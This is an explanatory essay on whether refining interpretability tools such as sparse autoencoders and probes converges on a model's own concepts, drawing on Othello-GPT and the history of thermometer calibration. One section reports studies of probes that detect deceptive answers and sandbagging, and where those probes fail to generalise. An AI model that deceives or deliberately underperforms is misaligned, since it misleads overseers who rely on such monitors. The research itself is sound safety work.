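# Whether refining interpretability tools by their task performance converges on a model's own concepts

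## Features, tasks and the refinement loop

Mechanistic interpretability research examines the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks produce their outputs. Much of this work looks for features, which are candidate units of a network's internal representation, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Nobody has a list of the features a large language model actually uses, so researchers who build tools for finding features score the tools on tasks, keep those that score well, alter them and score them again. It is an open question whether this process leads to the concepts the model itself works with or only to tools that suit the chosen tasks. The answer matters to anyone who wants to use such a tool to check what a model is doing.

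### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the main list that runs from layer to layer has 512 entries per token, so a researcher can treat each token's state as a point in 512-dimensional space.

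A neuron is a single unit of a network and outputs one number. Neurons would be easier to interpret if each stood for one thing, and a few nearly do. For example, some neurons in vision models respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most respond to several things with no evident connection, and researchers call them polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to plot. They gave it five features to store in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent from the input. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When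 each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, because an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours, but the interference is small when features seldom occur together. Larger spaces have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

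If language models work this way, their features are directions that span multiple neurons, and there are too many features for a simple rotation of the axes to give each one its own axis. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit firmly to any of them.

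### Probes and steering

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from a model's activations. The researcher collects texts, labels each one (for example, as honest or deceptive), records the activations $x$, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that a high value of $w \cdot x + b$ predicts the label. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

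Steering goes further by changing the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues illustrate the standard method with a medical chatbot that gives in when patients push back. The researcher writes pairs of texts, one in which the chatbot keeps to its assessment and one in which it gives in, and records the activations for both. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction, which the researcher adds to the model's activations while it writes its reply. If the chatbot then keeps to its assessment more often, the direction has some causal influence, but it may not be the only or main way the model represents the trait.

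Both techniques start from a human concept and search the network for something that matches it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) contrast this with reverse engineering, which first breaks the network into parts and then asks what each part does. The best-known tool for reverse engineering is the sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

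A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

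The list $f(x)$ is usually much longer than $x$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

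The first term is the reconstruction error, which is lower when the dictionary preserves more of the activation. It weights each part of the activation by its size, whether or not later layers use it. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which favors using few features at a time, on the assumption that only a few concepts are involved in any one token. The number $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to trade for a sparser description.

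Neither term in the loss measures what the model goes on to compute, and a low loss doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature each time, but it would reveal no structure.

Ordinary dictionaries have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model represents a comma as "punctuation" plus something specific to commas. An SAE with a feature for each must activate two features at every comma. If it merges both directions into one "comma" feature, it gets the same reconstruction with one active feature and a lower sparsity penalty. Once the same happens with full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a "punctuation" feature, although the model may well compute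 with that concept. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a partial form of this, known as feature absorption, in a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the feature for female words no longer activated on the name "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature activated instead.

### The loop in four steps

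SAE research advances through small comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes how a researcher changes the penalty or the activation function and shows that the new variant beats the old one on the usual scores, and others then build on the winner. This refinement loop has four steps.

1. Propose a feature method, meaning any procedure that extracts features from a model.
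2. Score it on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the goal nobody can measure directly.
3. Keep the method that scores best.
4. Change it and go back to the second step.

The SAE designs of 2023 to 2025 are examples of this loop. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) penalised the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty). Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ strongest features on each token (TopK). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, below which it counts as off. The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and makes each reconstruct the activation on its own, so that general features such as "punctuation" are preserved.

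TopK and JumpReLU were designed to correct a known fault in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which systematically underestimate how strongly features are active. This happens because the penalty increases with a feature's strength as well as its presence. Penalizing the number of active features would avoid the problem, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Both later designs work around this limitation.

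Both the designs and the scores changed over these rounds. Cunningham and colleagues relied largely on an automated interpretability score, in which a language model describes a feature from samples of text and then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Their features scored higher than neurons and standard statistical decompositions, though only barely in the last layer. In 2024, researchers mainly compared designs by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on this measure in the model Gemma 2 9B, but human and automated raters found randomly chosen features from the two designs about equally interpretable.

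*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) let the number of active features vary from token to token around a fixed average, and reconstruction improved again over TopK. Bussmann and colleagues then used the BatchTopK activation function in their main experiments, as the fourth step prescribes. Their Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than the standard design at reconstruction, the score that had decided the earlier rounds. But they had much less absorption, and were better at reading labelled concepts from a few features and at erasing a chosen concept without disturbing others. This counts as progress because researchers had changed what they measured, after noticing that larger SAEs kept improving on their training loss while often getting worse at practical tasks.

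According to Chanin, when proxy scores rank SAEs reliably, each round of refinement builds on the last and the field makes progress. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

### The model's variables or people's labels

A feature method can score highly either because it has found the model's ontology (the variables the model computes with, whether or not people have names for them) or because it has found directions that happen to match the labels people supplied.

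One of the scores that Gao and colleagues introduced uses 61 classification datasets, on properties such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset, they recorded how well the single best feature in the dictionary predicted the label. That result does not depend on the other features, so an SAE could contain thousands that correspond to nothing in the model without lowering its score. They acknowledge that the measure rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they train without labels, but a score like this reintroduces labels at the second step of the loop, and selecting SAEs by that score lets the labels influence the next design.

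Models do not always use the same concepts as people. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On a test set of anglers' photographs, "fish" and "fingers around a fish" apply to the same pictures, so no score on that set can distinguish them. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. A benchmark written beforehand would probably have tested whether the model carried digits.

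The difference has practical consequences for detecting deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, in role-play scenarios, then tested it on three other sets of deceptive and honest answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets built around insider trading, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on the new sets, using only the 100 main directions of the role-play activations, scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so those directions still carried the information needed to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. The role-play probe had learned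 a direction that worked for role-play, apparently by relying on superficial cues in those scenarios. A developer who tested it only on more role-play would not have discovered that it was less reliable on other kinds of deception.

This result comes from one model and concerns a probe rather than an SAE feature, and Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the model to check what their directions do. Other deception probes have generalised better. In *Rift* (2026), a detector built on Qwen models picked up deception in two other model families, and a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly, on average, in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Results are more mixed when the kind of deception changes rather than the language. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers 16 types of deception with a probe aimed at each, and the matching probe ranked among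 the top three for only eight of them. It is still unclear whether such probes work on AI agents that plan over many steps and use tools. A feature can score well on one set of prompts whether it tracks deception in general or something narrower.

There are two broad positions on where the refinement loop leads. The hopeful one is that more numerous and varied tasks will expose features that merely fit the labels, so the features that survive many rounds of selection should increasingly be the ones the model computes with. This view is compatible with the pragmatic programme in interpretability, whose supporters judge tools by their results on safety-related proxy tasks.

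Sceptics argue that tasks rule out too few explanations. Barez and colleagues observe that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour and fit the causal evidence, and that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect the choices of the person naming it. On this view, successive methods could come to agree because they were all selected on the same human tasks, even though the model computes with something else.

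## Stating what convergence would mean

Agreement between methods is not enough, so anyone running a refinement loop has to decide beforehand what a method should find in the model and how close a match counts as success.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend stating the quantity that would answer the question, the changes the researcher can make to the model, and the set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, a model's identifiability (whether the evidence fits only one answer, up to harmless changes) always depends on the tests available to the researcher.

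### Variables with a causal role

The most direct target is the set of variables that have a causal role in the model's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such variables to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, two sorting programs can return identical lists even though one swaps neighbouring items and the other repeatedly splits the list in half, and only explanatory faithfulness distinguishes them.

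On this view, a method succeeds if changing one of its features alters the later layers and the output as expected if the model computed with that variable. An accurate probe does not meet this standard. Successful steering may not either, because an intervention can work even when the researcher has misdescribed the variable, as happened with Othello-GPT (below).

### Natural latents

Another approach asks which concepts any good predictor of the same data would have to share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

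- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, the two observables are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Measuring either portion gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion by examining the other.

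The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must contain everything they have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from either observable, so it is part of what they have in common and Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if she can compute it from each observable alone. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

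The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result, and the theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. (In an earlier version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, under which one can drop any single observable without losing information about the latent.)

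In interpretability, Alice is the researcher and Bob is the language model. They must assign the same probabilities to two passages of a document, and the model's variables must account for the connection between the passages. If a feature is natural over the passages, the model's variables must then contain it. The language of a document, such as French, roughly meets the redundancy condition because any long passage reveals it. It fails the mediation condition because the passages are also connected by their topic and author.

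This target is attractive because it doesn't depend on a list of human labels. However, natural latents don't always exist, and a model may also compute with bookkeeping variables that don't reflect anything its inputs have in common. The guarantee is also only about information, so it doesn't identify the direction or layer where the model stores the variable. If a natural latent consists of two numbers, any reversible mixture of them is equally natural.

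### A working definition

A researcher can also use a definition that can be tested directly. Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it. A method succeeds on this definition if its features predict the concept in new text and changing them changes the related behaviour.

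A model may represent one concept in several ways, so two methods could find different features for it and both succeed. Treating the tests as the whole meaning of "feature" would be operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. The definition also needs a concept to start from. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that people have no words for, but acknowledge that most research focuses on concepts that people readily understand.

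The causal target is the one that matters for checking what a model is doing. Natural latents suggest which variables to expect in a model that predicts well, and the working definition sets a minimum standard for any candidate.

### Harmless and harmful differences

Even a perfect method would not reproduce the model's variables exactly. Suppose a variable contributes $a\,v$ to the activations, where $a$ is its strength and $v$ its direction. For any nonzero number $c$,

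$$a\,v = \frac{a}{c}\,(c\,v),$$

so a method that reports a direction twice as long with half the strength describes the same contribution. The same goes for a reversed direction with the sign of its strength reversed. The order in which a method lists its features is also arbitrary. According to Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, recovery up to order and scale (including sign) is the strongest result that any identifiability theorem can guarantee.

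Other differences change what a researcher would conclude:

- **Rotation** preserves all the information but makes each feature a mixture of several variables, so changing one feature disturbs several variables at once.
- **Splitting** divides one variable among several features. A researcher who switches off one of them leaves the others active and may underestimate what the variable does.
- **Merging** combines several variables in one feature, as with the "comma" feature that took over part of "punctuation". The researcher can then no longer change either variable alone.

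Splitting is sometimes an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that divides into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger SAE. If the model distinguishes the two meanings, the larger SAE is closer to the model. Whether a split does harm therefore depends on the model's variables, which the researcher doesn't know.

There may also be more than one correct list. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A list of all four describes the circuit correctly, and so does a list of just temperature and current. They conclude that the appropriate level of detail depends on the purpose and cannot be determined from the representation alone. With a neural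 network, a researcher can at least test which of these quantities the later layers respond to.

### The mean correlation coefficient

When researchers know the true variables, usually because they built the test data themselves, they often score a match with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces this use of it to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. The researcher records the values of the true variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and the found features $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_d$ on many inputs, correlates every variable with every feature, and pairs them one to one so that the average correlation, ignoring sign, is as high as possible:

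$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\,\text{corr}\!\left(z_j,\ \hat z_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing. Changes of order, sign and scale have no effect on the score.

Suppose a model classifies pictures by three yes-or-no variables, "large", "red" and "circle". Each is true of half the pictures, independently of the others. A method finds three features: one active on small shapes, one on red shapes and one on red circles. These are the correlations, ignoring sign:

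| True variable | Feature "small" | Feature "red" | Feature "red circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| circle | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The best pairing matches "large" with "small", "red" with "red" and "circle" with "red circle", so the MCC is $(1 + 1 + 0.58)/3 = 0.86$. Finding "small" instead of "large" does not lower the score, since it is the same variable with its sign reversed. The score is below 1 only because of the merged "red circle" feature.

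Now suppose 90% of the circles are red and 90% of the other shapes are not. The correlation between "circle" and "red circle" rises to 0.90 and the MCC to 0.97, although the features have not changed. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues proved more generally that when features are linear mixtures of the true variables, the MCC approaches 1 as those variables become more strongly correlated, even though the features remain mixed. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) addresses this by testing on data in which the concepts vary independently. It also matches each concept to its best feature separately, so a merged feature can count for two concepts.

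Joshi, Saulus and colleagues identify two further ways to get a misleadingly high score. If a method finds only one of ten variables, but does so perfectly, the MCC can still be 1 because it averages only over matched pairs. And if there are many features and few samples, some features will correlate with the true variables by chance. In one setting with half as many features as samples, noise scored 0.83. They advise using far more samples than features and reporting the score of a random representation as well.

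Whether to use the MCC also depends on which differences the researcher considers harmless. Someone who accepts rotations can use $R^2$ instead, the share of variation in the true variables that a linear probe predicts from all the features together. A rotated set of features can score perfectly on $R^2$ but poorly on the MCC. Researchers have no true variables to compare against in a large language model, so they compute the MCC between two training runs with different random starting points. This measures whether the runs agree, but both could be wrong in the same way.

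### Black and white, or mine and theirs

For Othello-GPT, a small transformer, researchers eventually found a better description of the model's variable. In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million random legal games, written only as sequences of moves, without the board or the rules. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

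Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, reduced the error to 1.7%, and they concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. They also adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen square as a different colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So "black" and "white" met both requirements of the working definition, prediction and causal relevance.

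Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. Interventions also became simpler, since adding a probe's direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. The model's predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 0.12 under the older method and 2.72 with no intervention.

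A little arithmetic shows why the old labels had seemed to need a nonlinear probe. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is theirs, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. A disc's colour is then

$$b = m\,t,$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. The two combinations that make a disc black are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the two that make it white are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both pairs have the same midpoint, so no straight line separates them and no linear probe can read the colour. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$. The nonlinearity came from the human label.

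The model predicts moves for each side in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. People, by contrast, naturally think of the board in terms of colours.

The nonlinear probe was highly accurate and the interventions succeeded despite the mistake, so neither result exposed it. Linear probes failed where the nonlinear one succeeded, and this led to a new hypothesis about the variable. Nanda and colleagues found supporting evidence inside the model, where some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attended only to one player's moves and switched players at every turn.

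A better baseline would have raised suspicion sooner. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a linear predictor that is given where players have placed discs but not which discs have since flipped. Adding the model's activations to this predictor changed its accuracy on black and white by $-0.001$, so the linear probe's 75% reflected only the placement of discs. For "mine" and "theirs", adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.180.

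Later work supports the new labels. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes for the relative board state were 99.4% accurate. After the researchers removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than chance. This suggests that the layer holds no second linear copy of the board, though it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in models trained on chess games, where linear probes work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

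The choice of target matters here. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so both carry the same information and the natural latent conditions would favour neither. The case for "mine" and "theirs" depends on how the model stores and uses that information. Researchers also had unusual advantages with Othello because they knew the rules and could compute the state of every square. In a language model, the equivalent of "mine" and "theirs" may be a variable nobody has thought to label.

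### Whether there is a complete list

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, doubts that a model has one finite list of features. He accepts that models represent many things as directions, but he questions what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a large enough catalogue of directions, each with one clear meaning, would completely describe the computation. Barez and colleagues likewise find support for the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, but substantial evidence against the idea that all representations are linear.

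One of Smith's objections is that a sufficiently wide SAE could learn a separate feature for each combination of concepts, which would obscure how the model builds the combinations. If a model represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but the SAE could learn nine. The Othello board raises the same issue. Separate probes for 64 squares with three possible states require 192 directions, although squares and states are distinct concepts that could combine. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses this structure instead of treating the probes as unrelated.

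Smith also argues that some variables make sense only within the computation. For example, a counter that tracks how often a program has repeated a step needn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who looks at the texts that activate it may find no pattern. A system can also use information without representing it explicitly. If a chess program chooses a move because of a long search through possible continuations, there may be no single variable that represents the reason for that choice. Smith concedes that language models may not perform such a search, but the example shows that a system's behaviour can depend on something no list of features would include.

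Even Othello-GPT has no single complete explanation. Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board first and then the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough once few squares are empty. Changing the directions that represent the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the model was still using the board.

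Even if Smith is right, methods could still converge in a narrower sense, by agreeing on the variables behind a particular behaviour for specified inputs and layers, as researchers now largely do for the Othello board. The methods could agree without producing the same list of variables. For example, a dictionary of six colour and shape features would agree with a dictionary of nine colour-shape combinations if a researcher could translate each into the other and both led to the same predictions about the effects of changing the model's activations.

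This narrower convergence would support the claim that a model uses a particular variable, but not the claim that it lacks one. For example, a developer who found no feature for deception in a converged catalogue could not conclude that the model was incapable of deceiving, because the catalogue might omit whatever produces deception.

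## Refining a measure without a standard: the thermometer

Nobody has a list of a language model's variables, so researchers cannot check a feature method against the right answer. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by a private standard (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name). Over the next two centuries, physicists built thermometers that agreed to within a fraction of a degree and connected them to a general theory of heat. Philosophers disagree about whether this brought physicists closer to a real quantity or only made their practice more coherent, and the same question arises for feature methods.

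### The problem of nomic measurement

Anyone who uses an evenly marked mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms. The obvious test is to plot mercury's volume against its temperature and look for a straight line, but this requires a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement (*nomos* is Greek for "law"). The NYU notes break it into four steps:

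1. A researcher wants to measure a quantity $X$.
2. Nobody can observe $X$ directly, so the researcher infers it from something observable, $Y$.
3. The inference requires a law, $X = f(Y)$.
4. No experiment can establish the form of $f$, because that would require knowing the values of both $X$ and $Y$.

A good theory of heat could supply $f$, but physicists would need a trustworthy thermometer to establish such a theory, as Chang points out in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*.

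In practice, thermometer makers chose $f$ by convention. On the Celsius scale, they marked the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divided the space between into equal parts. If $V$ is the volume of the liquid, the reading is

$$t = 100\,\frac{V - V_0}{V_{100} - V_0}.$$

This makes thermometers agree at 0 and 100 whatever liquid they contain, but not in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

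### Fixed points

The first standard was touch. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, were tubes of liquid with no numbers, and people trusted them because the liquid generally rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the thermoscope over touch, and Chang describes an experiment that shows why. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, that water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives a single reading.

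A numbered scale also needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The boiling of water was less suitable than it seemed. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on water's boiling point. Differences in air pressure explained only part of this. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively.

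Experimenters eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a more reliable fixed point than boiling water. Chang says they had to manufacture their fixed points, meaning that they had to learn which vessels, pressures and impurities gave repeatable results, not that they settled the results by agreement.

### Regnault's comparison

Fixed points did not settle which liquid was right between them. In 1772 De Luc tried to find out by mixing hot and cold water. If equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 end up at temperature $T$, and no heat escapes, the heat gained by the cold water equals the heat lost by the hot water:

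$$\int_0^T c(\theta)\,d\theta = \int_T^{100} c(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $c(\theta)$ is the heat needed to warm the water by one degree at temperature $\theta$. If $c$ is constant, $T$ is exactly 50, and the best thermometer is the one reading closest to 50. Water boiled at 80 on De Luc's scale, so the halfway point was 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers.

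However, De Luc had no independent evidence that $c$ was constant. If hot water needs more heat per degree than cold water, $T$ is above 50. The chemist John Dalton argued in 1808 that mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, while the mineralogist René-Just Haüy had argued that they were cooler. Each relied on a different version of the theory that heat is a material substance, so anyone using this method to choose a thermometer had to choose a theory first.

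In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest requirement, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading in the same situation. This requirement assumes only that temperature, like any real physical property, has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value.

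Mercury thermometers failed the test. Regnault made them with different kinds of glass, calibrated them at the same fixed points and compared them at higher temperatures (all in °C):

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At 350°C the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared air thermometers filled to different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

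Regnault's apparatus still relied on mercury thermometers, which he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in its connecting tubes. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held too little air for an error there to have had much effect, and that Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

Comparability was necessary but didn't prove a thermometer correct. Regnault hadn't shown that air expands evenly with temperature. His test also couldn't have chosen between two types of thermometer that were each self-consistent but disagreed with each other. This was a real possibility, because a gas thermometer filled with sulfuric acid differed from an air thermometer by almost three degrees near 320°C.

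### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat $Q_1$ from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest, $Q_2$, to something colder. For an ideal engine, the ratio of $Q_1$ to $Q_2$ depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. In the later version of his scale, Thomson made this ratio the definition:

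$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 373 units of heat for every 273 it released.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson still had to connect his definition to real thermometers. He and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much their temperature changed. An ideal gas would not change temperature, so they could use the size of the change to calculate how far a real gas thermometer departed from the absolute scale. They measured the change with the same kind of ordinary thermometer that they used the results to correct.

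Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: researchers use an imperfect measure to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. The sense of touch gave people grounds to trust the thermoscope, which they then used to correct touch. Regnault used mercury thermometers to help build the air thermometer, which then revealed their errors. Physicists extended the scale to lower temperatures in the same way. To find mercury's freezing point, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury kept contracting regularly down to that point. Claude Pouillet later measured the freezing point with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. These instruments had different weaknesses, but they all gave about −40°C.

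Chang says that when successive corrections converge, the result is stable enough to build on, but he does not conclude that the readings approached the truth. He adds that iteration can also reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and researchers then have to start again from somewhere else.

### Operationalism

The physicist Percy Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) gives an account of measurement on which much of this history would make no sense. Bridgman had been impressed by Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two distant events simply are or aren't simultaneous, but Einstein asked how an observer would determine this and found that the answer depends on the observer's motion. Bridgman thought physicists could avoid such surprises if they defined every concept by what they do to apply it. A concept, he wrote, "is synonymous with a corresponding set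 of operations". On this view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are two concepts, and strictly they should have different names.

On this view, mercury temperature and air temperature are different quantities. So Regnault could show that one was more reproducible, but not that it was a better measure of what people had been measuring all along. Nobody can even say that a series of instruments is converging on temperature, only that their readings have become more alike. Bridgman accepted that physicists could keep one name for two procedures whose results agree wherever both apply, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

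The same consequences follow for a refinement loop. If "feature" means whatever a particular SAE finds, a new SAE design can't find the model's features more accurately than the old one, because it changes what "feature" means. And if it means whatever scores well on a benchmark, the benchmark can't be wrong about what counts as a feature.

Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) reviews several objections from philosophers. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid, so we can't ask whether it measures the right thing. Carl Hempel argued that science would end up with a great many separate concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is to describe nature with a few connected ones. Useful theoretical concepts may also have no direct measurement procedure, as in Bridgman's own example of stress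 inside a solid body. In 1938 Bridgman admitted that equating meaning with operations went too far when taken out of context.

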